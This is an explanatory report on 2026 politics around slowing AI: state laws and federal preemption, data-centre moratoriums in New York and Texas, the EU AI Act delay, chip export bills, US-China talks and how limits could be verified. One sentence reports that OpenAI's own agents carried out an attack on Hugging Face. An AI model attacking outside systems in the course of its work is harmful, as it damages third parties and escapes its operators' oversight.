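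The number of bills partly supports this complaint, although by CCIA's count states enacted only about one in nine of the bills introduced in 2025. A company has to obey only the laws that pass, but it may feel obliged to track the other bills too. CCIA's $600 billion estimate is weaker evidence. It depends on the association's assumption that preemption would speed up adoption, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not restrict who may use AI, so the estimate is a poor measure of what those two laws cost.

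A better argument for a national rule on frontier models is that a catastrophe would cross state borders. A developer also can't train a separate model for each state, so California's legislators can end up deciding how a company builds a model that people use in Texas. Fiefia partly agrees, and would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

But he thinks states had to step in because Congress had not acted, and that they can try out different rules that Congress can learn from. The 203 legislators similarly said that years without federal rules on social media had left families exposed to harm. State lawmakers also worry about how fast AI is changing. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said of the proposed freeze. Even if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every six months, about half as fast as METR has measured since 2024, AI could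 complete tasks 64 times as long by the end of a three-year freeze.

Butler proposes that Congress address the problem of differing state laws by copying the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to add their own, and courts could deal with any direct conflicts. This would give companies a common standard, but a stricter one than most of them have been lobbying for.

The two sides were partly arguing about different laws. Schruers's examples concern age checks and definitions that affect thousands of businesses. The FRONTIER Act would leave most of those laws alone, so it would do little for the small firms that industry groups say they want to help. It would override the frontier safety laws, which already resemble each other and apply to a few very rich companies.

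### What the new Congress can do

From January 2027 Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate. If Trump vetoes the bill, they need two thirds of each chamber to override him, which means 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member votes.

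| Step | Votes needed | Democrats have | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Get past the 60-vote rule in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats could realistically win over four Republican senators, since some Republicans in Congress have themselves proposed slowing AI. Overriding a veto would be much harder, so Democrats probably need a bill that Trump will sign. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told AP that Democrats might do well to match their proposals to the March framework, but he doubted that such a bill would satisfy their voters. Trump might want more preemption than a floor provides, and Democrats would lose more of their allies as they conceded more.

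If Congress passes nothing, the state laws stay in force and more may follow. Democrats won six governorships in November, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of the government in six more states. Companies now have more reason to accept a federal law with real duties, because waiting could leave them with stricter state laws. The administration can still use its task force to sue states, and a court ruling in its favour would weaken the states' position.

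By 4 December lawmakers had not agreed whether a federal law should override state ones. AVERI's Nat Purser told AP she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress. None of the three speakers at the Washington debate expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. HB 286 died in Utah's Senate, but Fiefia plans to bring it back next session as a senator.

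## How did opposition to data centres become a brake?

No American state limits how fast a company may train more capable models, but in July 2026 New York stopped issuing permits for the large data centres that train and run them. A company can usually train a model without official approval and can then copy it to another country. A data centre is fixed in place, and its developer needs a site, electricity, often a great deal of water, and the consent of officials whom the neighbours can vote out. Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* points out that each of these needs gives opponents a decision to organise around.

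### Where a project can get stuck

The table's examples come from Jordan and Stoll's *Local Governments are Learning How to Negotiate With Data Center Developers* (2025), Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026), The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

| What the project needs | Who usually decides | How it has gone wrong for developers |
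|---|---|---|
| Land with the right zoning | Town or county council | Tucson's council unanimously opposed a $3.6 billion Amazon campus in August 2025 |
| Environmental permits | State regulator | New York stopped issuing many permits for centres of 50 megawatts or more |
| Water | Local or state authorities | Voters in one Kansas community banned centres that use over 100,000 gallons a day for ten years |
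| A grid connection | Utility, grid operator and state regulator | Texas stopped approving large connections in August 2026 |

A council can hurt a project just by delaying it. Prince George's County in Maryland paused new proposals for 180 days after more than 20,000 people signed a petition. During such a delay, the developer may still be paying for land and loans. In Texas, most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt to enter the grid operator's first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That is $25 million for a 500-megawatt campus.

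A refusal isn't always final either. Jordan and Stoll wrote three months after the Tucson vote that the Amazon project might still go ahead.

### Meta in Zeewolde

Opponents won one of their clearest local victories in the Netherlands, before the current AI boom. In February 2021 Meta proposed a 200-megawatt data centre on 410 acres of farmland outside Zeewolde, a town of about 22,000 people that used at most half as much electricity as the data centre would have. Officials had negotiated with Meta for two years while keeping the company's name out of public records, and many residents resented the secrecy as much as the building.

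Residents and farmers organised a petition and put up posters, and Extinction Rebellion activists occupied the public hall of the council building. Other campaigners lobbied the national parliament, because the state owned part of the land. Both chambers passed motions urging ministers to use that ownership as leverage.

The council approved the project anyway, in December 2021. But the delay had lasted long enough for voters to replace the councillors who approved it, and a local party that opposed the project won the most seats in the council elections the following March. Meta suspended its plans that month and dropped them in the summer, though it remained free to build elsewhere.

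### Who opposes data centres, and who defends them

In the United States, the coalition trying to slow data centres is much larger than the one trying to slow frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports an estimate of 843 opposition groups, with at least one in every state except Hawaii. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. Yoder's *Climate activists take on a new foe* (2026) describes how climate activists joined too, as national climate policy stalled and local fights offered winnable goals.

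National organisations followed the local ones. In June 2026 the environmental group Food & Water Watch organised a letter to Congress from more than 500 groups, including Greenpeace USA and Friends of the Earth, and helped launch the Stop Data Centers Coalition. Common Dreams' *Alarmed by 'Rapid, Largely Unregulated Rise' of AI Data Centers* (2026) quotes the groups' complaints about electricity prices, water, fossil fuels, lost jobs and economic concentration.

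The opposition includes many Republicans. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) describes Georgia and Indiana, both Republican-leaning states, as leading the resistance. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's electricity commission, their first statewide wins for state office there in nearly two decades. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, said data centres were a close second to the cost of living among voters' concerns. Common Dreams' *Elevating Data Center Activism for the 2028 Election* (2026), an opinion piece, cites polling in which support for a data centre near one's home fell from 43% to 21% in eight months.

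Cloud companies, property developers, many utilities and the building-trades unions, whose members want the construction work, support building data centres. Their trade association, the Data Center Coalition, says data centres supported 4.7 million American jobs in 2023 and generated $162 billion in tax revenue, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. "Supported" is a loose term, and far fewer people work in the data centres themselves.

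Abilene in Texas, where Oracle is developing a very large campus, shows why a local government might still approve a data centre. The town's sales tax revenue through May was 34% higher than a year earlier, and Oracle's representatives say the town will collect about $30 million a year even after a tax reduction. They also promise 1,000 long-term jobs, while The Texas Tribune reported that about 100 people would be needed to run the campus. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports both job figures and adds that rents in Abilene have risen by nearly 50%, so the boom may hurt tenants while benefiting homeowners.

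### Do data centres raise electricity bills?

Whether a new data centre raises other people's bills depends on how much it costs to supply and who pays. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours pays $1,000 towards those costs. A new data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours.

| What happens | The household's share of fixed costs |
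|---|---|
| No data centre | $1,000 |
| The existing grid can supply the data centre | $833 |
| The utility spends $400 million a year more, and all customers share the cost | $1,167 |
| The data centre pays the extra $400 million itself | $833 |

The numbers are invented, but real studies have found both effects. In *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (2025), Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared US states between 2019 and 2024. They found that a 10% increase in electricity demand was associated with prices about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower, which fits the second row. But companies may also choose to build where power is cheap, and the average price can fall while households pay more. We also can't learn much from this result about places that have run out of spare capacity.

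For *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), consultants to the state's legislative audit commission modelled the grid with different amounts of data-centre growth. The commission found that data centres were covering their own costs at the time, but that growth would require expensive new power plants and lines. By 2040, a typical household customer of Dominion Energy, the state's largest utility, could pay $14 to $37 a month more, before inflation. The forecast depends on how many of the planned centres companies build, but it is a better guide than the unsourced claim in Tom's Hardware that one Virginia data centre raised residents' bills by 76%.

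Companies have responded by offering to pay. In March 2026 President Trump invited large technology companies to the White House to commit to developing their own power generation, and said they needed "some PR help". Meta has agreed to buy power for its Hyperion centre from the utility Entergy Louisiana, which claims Meta's payments will save other customers $20 billion over 20 years. Entergy profits from the deal, so an independent regulator's calculation would be more convincing.

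Some states make payment compulsory. In New York, Governor Hochul ordered a programme requiring data centres to pay more for energy or supply their own (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). A proposed standard contract in Texas would make large users pay the full cost of the equipment that connects them to the grid.

A company that builds its own gas plant may avoid objections about electricity bills but raise new ones about air pollution. Musk's Colossus 2 data centre ran on 59 unpermitted gas turbines that released thousands of tons of pollutants into mostly Black communities in Mississippi.

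### The two Texas pauses

Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from joining Texas's main power grid less than a year after calling the state the epicentre of AI. Developers had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts of electricity, more than five times the grid's record peak. About 90% of this was for data centres.

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Abbott ordered ERCOT, the grid operator for most of the state, and the state's utility commission to audit every data centre seeking a connection before letting it proceed. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says the order covered every type and size. ERCOT postponed its first group study of large power users, known as Batch Zero, and stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. The order may not apply to the roughly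 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or to off-grid centres that generate their own electricity on site.

According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, and expected use of power and water, and explain how they would limit noise and traffic. Cobler (2026) notes in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* that ERCOT had already planned some of these audits. The governor therefore mainly changed their timing and scope.

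On 21 September Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits. The campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance soon found that the regulator was still clearing some permits. The regulator said it had suspended them, and then shut down its automated filing system. On 16 November it resumed normal reviews, even though ERCOT's findings were not due until 10 December. The first permit after reviews resumed appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project.

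Some press reports treated this as the end of the whole freeze, but National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid connections. A developer could therefore get permission to build and still be unable to connect.

The 474-gigawatt figure overstates what the pause held up. Some developers request connections at several sites for one project, and the head of the utility commission said in June that much of the demand would never come to Texas. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from the Batch Zero study. It provisionally placed 204 projects in its top tier. Those projects total 66 gigawatts, still more than two thirds of the grid's record demand.

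Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules. She takes office in January 2027. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that both Democrats and Republicans had fought projects across the state, so her position could keep support in some districts even if they change party.

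### Town votes and state moratoriums

On 3 November 2026, voters supported new limits or requirements for data centres in 40 of 41 local ballots, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). NDTV Profit reports 43 cities, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures while some results were still missing. Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a full-year tally by the election site Ballotpedia, in which voters favoured limits in 46 of 47 decided measures. The trackers probably differ on what counts as a data-centre measure, but they all show voters favouring limits.

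The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to require public hearings before large industrial projects are approved. In Ohio, which held about half the votes, the cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres outright, with 76% and 77% support. Most of the measures were milder and all were local, although The New Republic wrote in its headline that all ten states voted to ban data centres. The most common type capped electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, and some were pauses of about 180 days.

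A 25-megawatt cap allows an ordinary data centre but excludes the kind that trains frontier models. The first six buildings at Abilene can together use about 618 megawatts, or roughly 100 each, so even one could use about four times the cap.

Residents' petitions produced more than half of the measures, so the votes took place in towns where people were already angry, not in a random sample of the country. Campaigners claim that technology companies and their allies outspent them by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, the spending had very little effect.

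State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review, writing for developers, expects that existing centres will face less competition and may charge higher rents. Their owners could therefore profit from a local ban, like the bootleggers in Yandle's theory, whether or not they supported it.

New York's moratorium of 14 July was the first by a state. For up to a year, the state will not issue discretionary permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more unless the application was already complete. Governor Hochul will lift the ban when the state finishes its new environmental standards. The legislature had passed a stricter bill with a threshold of 20 megawatts. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, predicted that investment would go to other states.

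By the end of March, legislators in 14 states had proposed statewide moratoriums on data centres. Maine's legislature passed one in the spring, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Even Loudoun County in Virginia, the country's best-known data-centre hub, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline on the trade site DCD.

### How many projects have opponents stopped?

The most widely quoted totals come from Data Center Watch, whose *Q1 2026* report (2026) recorded more disrupted projects than in any previous quarter. The table also includes Data Center Watch's earlier figures, taken from WIRED and PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion* (2026), and a later one from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

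| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 17 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | – | About $156 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

Researchers find these projects in news reports, legal filings and social media. They count a project's full value whether opponents block it or only delay it by a few months. For example, the $98 billion includes a $17 billion development near Atlanta that stalled when the county adopted a 180-day moratorium. Tom's Hardware reported in a headline that opponents had "blocked" 45 projects, although that total includes delays. A company can also move a blocked project to another town, in which case the country still gets the data centre, but later.

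Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, a security company that sells risk analysis to AI companies. Miquel Vila, who wrote its report, says the project is separate from that work and takes no money from clients. But the project sells its detailed reports, which are worth more if opposition looks like a serious risk. Vila also acknowledges that more construction and more press attention could both raise the report's totals. The totals are good evidence that opposition spread, but they are a poor guide to how much computing power it kept from AI companies.

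### A local grievance and a national bill

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill that would link the local movement with the campaign for safer AI. It would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres across the country until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation. That legislation would have to protect households from higher bills and protect the environment, and also cover federal oversight of AI systems and jobs lost to automation. It would also have to require union labour on data-centre construction, which might appeal to the building trades, though they would first have to accept a halt to the work.

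When Sanders introduced the moratorium bill, he said AI could affect "our very survival as human beings on this planet", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Food & Water Watch backed it for more practical reasons. People who fear AI could cause human extinction were already arguing among themselves about whether to support such a moratorium.

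A trial by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, suggests safety campaigners would have to change their message to win over data centres' neighbours. It tested 11 arguments about AI's harms on 3,467 people. Environmental damage had the strongest link with willingness to act, and the risk of extinction had the weakest. The trial measured what people said they were willing to do, which is easier than attending a council meeting. Safety campaigners who campaign on water use will also attract people who want a different result. Many neighbours would be satisfied if the developer moved to the next county or paid for its own power, but neither would make a frontier model safer.

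Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the Sanders bill. John Fetterman, a Democratic senator, agreed with the interior secretary that a moratorium would be a "surrender flag" to China. But after the November elections, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Trump, who has accused communities that reject data centres of wanting to be "backwards and poor", could still veto it. Overriding a veto would take dozens of Republican votes, even if every Democrat voted to override.

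## Do the same coalitions form in Europe and over trade with China?

Some of the same coalitions form in Europe. European companies, like American ones, asked for AI rules to take effect later, and privacy groups and trade unions opposed the delay. Chip exports to China split the industry, because Nvidia has long wanted to sell there while Anthropic and OpenAI want Congress to restrict what it sells. Alliances that depend on super PACs and on the balance between Republicans and Democrats are much more specific to the United States.

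### Stopping the clock on the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes effect in stages. Developers of general-purpose models, including frontier models, have had duties under it since August 2025. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due to take on a larger set of duties in August 2026. They would have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people could oversee the system. Companies that build AI into regulated products, such as medical devices, had until August 2027.

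In June 2025 the European branch of CCIA, the trade group that also fights American state laws, asked EU leaders to pause the AI Act. On 3 July more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act's duties for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They included Airbus, Mercedes-Benz, the French AI developer Mistral and ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. Mistral nevertheless agreed that month to follow the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, while Meta refused.

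The companies' best argument was that the standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that tell a company how to comply. A company can't test its product against a standard that doesn't exist yet. Sweden's prime minister had already called for a pause for this reason, and Polish and Czech politicians were also open to one. The European Commission at first ruled out a pause. In November France and Germany asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk duties, and the Commission proposed a delay the next day as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law.

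More than 100 civil-society groups and trade unions objected to the package, which they saw as a historic retreat on digital rights. A delay does not harm the company, but job applicants rejected by a biased program must wait longer for protection. Company experts also sit on the committees that write the standards, so delaying the law until those standards are ready could reward slow work. The Commission had proposed this, with final deadlines in case the standards never came, but lawmakers kept only the deadlines.

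According to National Law Review, the changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

| Duties | What the companies asked for | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems such as hiring software | Two more years | 16 months, to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | Two more years | 12 months, to August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Two more years | No general delay |

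The companies therefore got half to two thirds of the extra time they wanted for high-risk systems. The delay makes it easier for employers and banks to adopt AI, but has little effect on how fast anyone trains frontier models.

The same law bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The bans followed an outcry in early 2026 over xAI's chatbot Grok, which had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. So politicians could vote to delay the rules on hiring software and still tell voters they had been strict with AI.

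Leading the Future's method of spending heavily against a single legislator would be hard to copy in Europe. Members of the European Parliament mostly win their seats through national party lists, and the next election is not until 2029. Some countries, including France, forbid companies to fund parties or campaigns. Companies spend on lobbyists instead. In 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the technology industry's annual lobbying in Brussels at €151 million, a third more than two years earlier. That sum covers all digital law, so it doesn't show how much companies spent lobbying for the delay. They also had less need to intimidate legislators, because several governments already wanted a delay to help their own industries.

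European governments also have mixed positions on speed. In September 2026, two months after the delay took effect, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea.

### How an export control slows a rival

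The number of chips a developer can obtain affects how quickly it can train a large model. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the run needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 100 days on 29,000 chips. A developer with only 5,800 chips needs 500 days, and its rivals may have released several better models by then.

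An export control slows a developer only if the developer can't get computing power another way. A Chinese company can rent chips in another country, buy smuggled ones or use chips made in China. It can also find training methods that need fewer operations, which no export rule prevents. US lawmakers tried to close the other routes at the end of 2026 with three bills, which Eastland describes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

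| Bill | Route it would close | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Buying or renting the best chips | No sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, and limits on remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Making chips in China | Tighter limits on the chipmaking tools that companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron may sell there |

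Lau and colleagues describe the AI OVERWATCH ban as permanent, so negotiators may have shortened it. Even a permanent ban would change little at first, because the Trump administration already keeps Blackwell chips from China, and the H200, which it allows, is one generation older. The ban would mainly stop a president from changing that policy in a trade deal.

According to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the bill's other original idea was to require the Commerce Department to give Congress 30 days' notice of certain licences and to let Congress block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. This power was weaker than it sounds, because a president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution.

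The MATCH Act would press America's allies to follow American policy, first through negotiation and then by applying American controls directly to foreign companies. ASML expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so it has more to lose from the bill than Nvidia has from the other two bills. ASML won one concession, which would let toolmakers continue to service restricted machines in China with American permission.

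### Sellers against buyers

Nvidia earns money from every chip it sells, whoever buys it. Anthropic and OpenAI buy computing power and compete with Chinese developers, so a control that loses Nvidia a customer may weaken one of their rivals. The Business Times reports that Anthropic and OpenAI support all three bills. As in Yandle's theory, Amodei's fear that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first and the companies' commercial interest are both reasons for that support, so the support doesn't show which one motivated them.

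Campaigners for safer AI and politicians hostile to China also want tighter controls. Elizabeth Warren, one of the most left-wing Democrats in the Senate, backs all three bills and sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act with the Republican Jim Banks. This coalition seeks to slow AI development only in China, and several of its members want American AI to advance as fast as possible.

On the other side, Nvidia had help from the White House and from its Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) relays a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its planned conditions for H200 sales. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views, and Teter passed their responses on to American officials. It isn't clear whether the department changed anything as a result.

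In 2025 this alliance defeated the GAIN AI Act, Banks's proposal to let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could. Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support, and didn't need a super PAC to do so. Negotiators left the proposal out of that year's defence bill. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

Support for controls was broad in January 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act. In July, lawmakers were trying to put all three measures into the defence bill, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objection. But the version the House passed that month contained no comparable limits.

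The scandal mainly changed the behaviour of party leaders, who decide what reaches a vote. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, saw a growing consensus for restrictions in November, and that John Thune, who leads the Senate, called new limits very likely. Most Republicans had stayed quiet a year earlier when the administration approved H200 sales. The election gave them another reason to act, because Democrats take over both chambers in January and Republicans who want to write the terms have to do so by the end of the year.

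By then, Nvidia had less business in China to protect. It had stopped selling H200 chips to China and told investors to expect no revenue from there, although it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. It also began requiring some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking software. An industry group that includes Nvidia had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

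According to Eastland, the leaders of both chambers and the relevant committees had agreed by 4 December to put the three bills in the final defence package. The House and Senate still had to vote on a common text. In July, when MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* described the process, the Senate had not begun to debate its own version. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wants the money for defence and the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, whose campaign group wants safer AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass as high as 65%.

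Huang's main argument against controls is that if Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei gets a protected market there and can use the income to improve its own chips. Controls could then slow Chinese AI for a few years but leave China with a stronger chip industry. The MATCH Act partly addresses this, since Huawei can't easily make better chips without better tools. If China learns to make the tools too, the United States will lose much of its influence over how fast Chinese companies train models.

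### A hotline without a speed limit

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in September 2026 to discuss AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump calls AI "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, and the White House said Xi had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel, but said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

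Neither account mentions a limit on training or release. Trump said the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel could still be useful in an emergency, for example if agents from one country attacked systems in the other. But OpenAI took a week after the Hugging Face attack ended to find out that its own agents were responsible, so an American official could not have warned China any sooner.

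China's response to Amodei was much colder than its response to Trump. According to Alberto, the Global Times complained that Amodei wanted to keep China out of the global governance of AI. From Beijing's perspective, Amodei's plan to seek a safety agreement while "holding the line on export controls" looks like the United States offering a mutual slowdown while also trying to slow China down unilaterally.

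The Chinese government has not rejected cooperation on safety. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for coordination against AI's risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, a move that two Chinese ministries opposed. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting that did not resolve the dispute over chips.

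### The British proposal

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July 2026, wants a wider agreement. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, whose presidency Britain takes over in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
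- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these would limit how fast AI is developed, although Burnham's main worry is AI that builds its own successors. The compact is closer to the American transparency laws than to Amodei's waiting periods, which makes it easier to sign. Burnham hopes leaders will sign it at a summit in November 2027. He also said that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

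The alliance behind the proposal resembles the one in California. Burnham spoke to Amodei and Hassabis two days before he announced it, and he relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute. Britain's musicians and publishers had defeated the government's copyright plan, but that was a separate fight. No American party or super PAC was involved, but Burnham still needs an American president to agree, and Trump says the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) also reports that the American counterpart of Britain's institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget.

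### What would each side have to verify?

It is hard to prove that a country has broken a promise to keep AI under human control. A limit on training is more specific, and each country would want to know whether the other was obeying it.

| What each side needs to know | How it could find out | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Where the other side's large data centres are | Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales records | A government can spread chips over many small sites |
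| How many chips the other side has | Factory records, inspections and location tracking | Each country makes some chips that the other can't trace |
| Whether the chips are training a model above the limit | Inspectors who examine records and repeat parts of a training run | Inspectors could steal secrets |
| Whether a company is using a restricted model to build the next one | Evaluators inside the company | Very little is visible from outside |

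Inspectors would have to count the chips very accurately. A country with 3 million chips as fast as the H200 can carry out the 10²⁶-operation training run in 100 days with less than 1% of them. Inspectors who accounted for 98% of the chips could still miss enough for two such runs at once.

One way to check where a chip is uses the time it takes to answer a message. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies after *t* milliseconds is at most

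*d* = 200 × *t* / 2

kilometres away, because the signal has to go there and back. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away and can't be in China. The owner can delay a reply but can't make the signal go faster, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved. The method also fails if the owner can copy the chip's secret key and answer from another machine.

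The Chip Security Act could give American officials this kind of information about chips sold abroad, but it wouldn't cover Huawei's chips or give Chinese officials any information about data centres in Texas. China also distrusts tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, had a hidden way to locate it or turn it off. Nvidia denied that it did.

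A complete halt would be easier to verify than pacing. An idle data centre uses much less electricity than a busy one, so inspectors could check Bostrom's proposed suspension of large training runs, at least at the biggest sites, without seeing any code. Under a pacing agreement, data centres would still be busy serving customers, and inspectors would have to check whether some chips were also training a new model. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, but the slower development he prefers needs more intrusive inspections between countries that don't trust each other.

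Embedded evaluators could supply the missing information if both countries accepted them. But Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to protect the new model's weights from theft, so it would be unlikely to welcome Chinese officials with employee-like access. Chinese companies would object to American evaluators for the same reason. A third country could do the testing instead, and Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's expertise to other governments. But he also told the United Nations in September that Britain was America's closest ally, which may make it harder for him to persuade China that British testers are neutral.

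## Has any of this changed the pace of AI?

AI models kept improving through the autumn of 2026, and no public measurement shows a slowdown after the September calls for one. The calls may still have had an effect, but nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without them.

If progress slows in 2027, Anthropic's training delay could be the reason, but so could a shortage of chips or electricity, or a run of failed research ideas. If progress speeds up, efforts to slow it may still have worked, since it might otherwise have sped up more. Researchers could compare a company that paused with a rival that kept training, but there are only a few such companies, and each reacts to what the others do.

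The public also sees new models late. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. METR, which studied them, calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, a variant of Model 3. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had tested an earlier version that was better at AI research than the released one. November's releases therefore mostly reflect decisions Anthropic made before or around the time of Amodei's September essay. The training run it postponed to January will affect even later releases.

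### Capabilities, task lengths and spending

The research institute Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Old scores can shift by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index, as Globaia explains beside its chart of the data.

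| Release date | Model with the highest score so far | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Models without this ability improved by 6 points a year. A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the change to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

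The biggest change of pace in the index thus has a plausible technical cause, the appearance of reasoning models. Governor Newsom's veto of California's SB 1047 in the same month is a less likely cause, because OpenAI released o1-mini 17 days before it.

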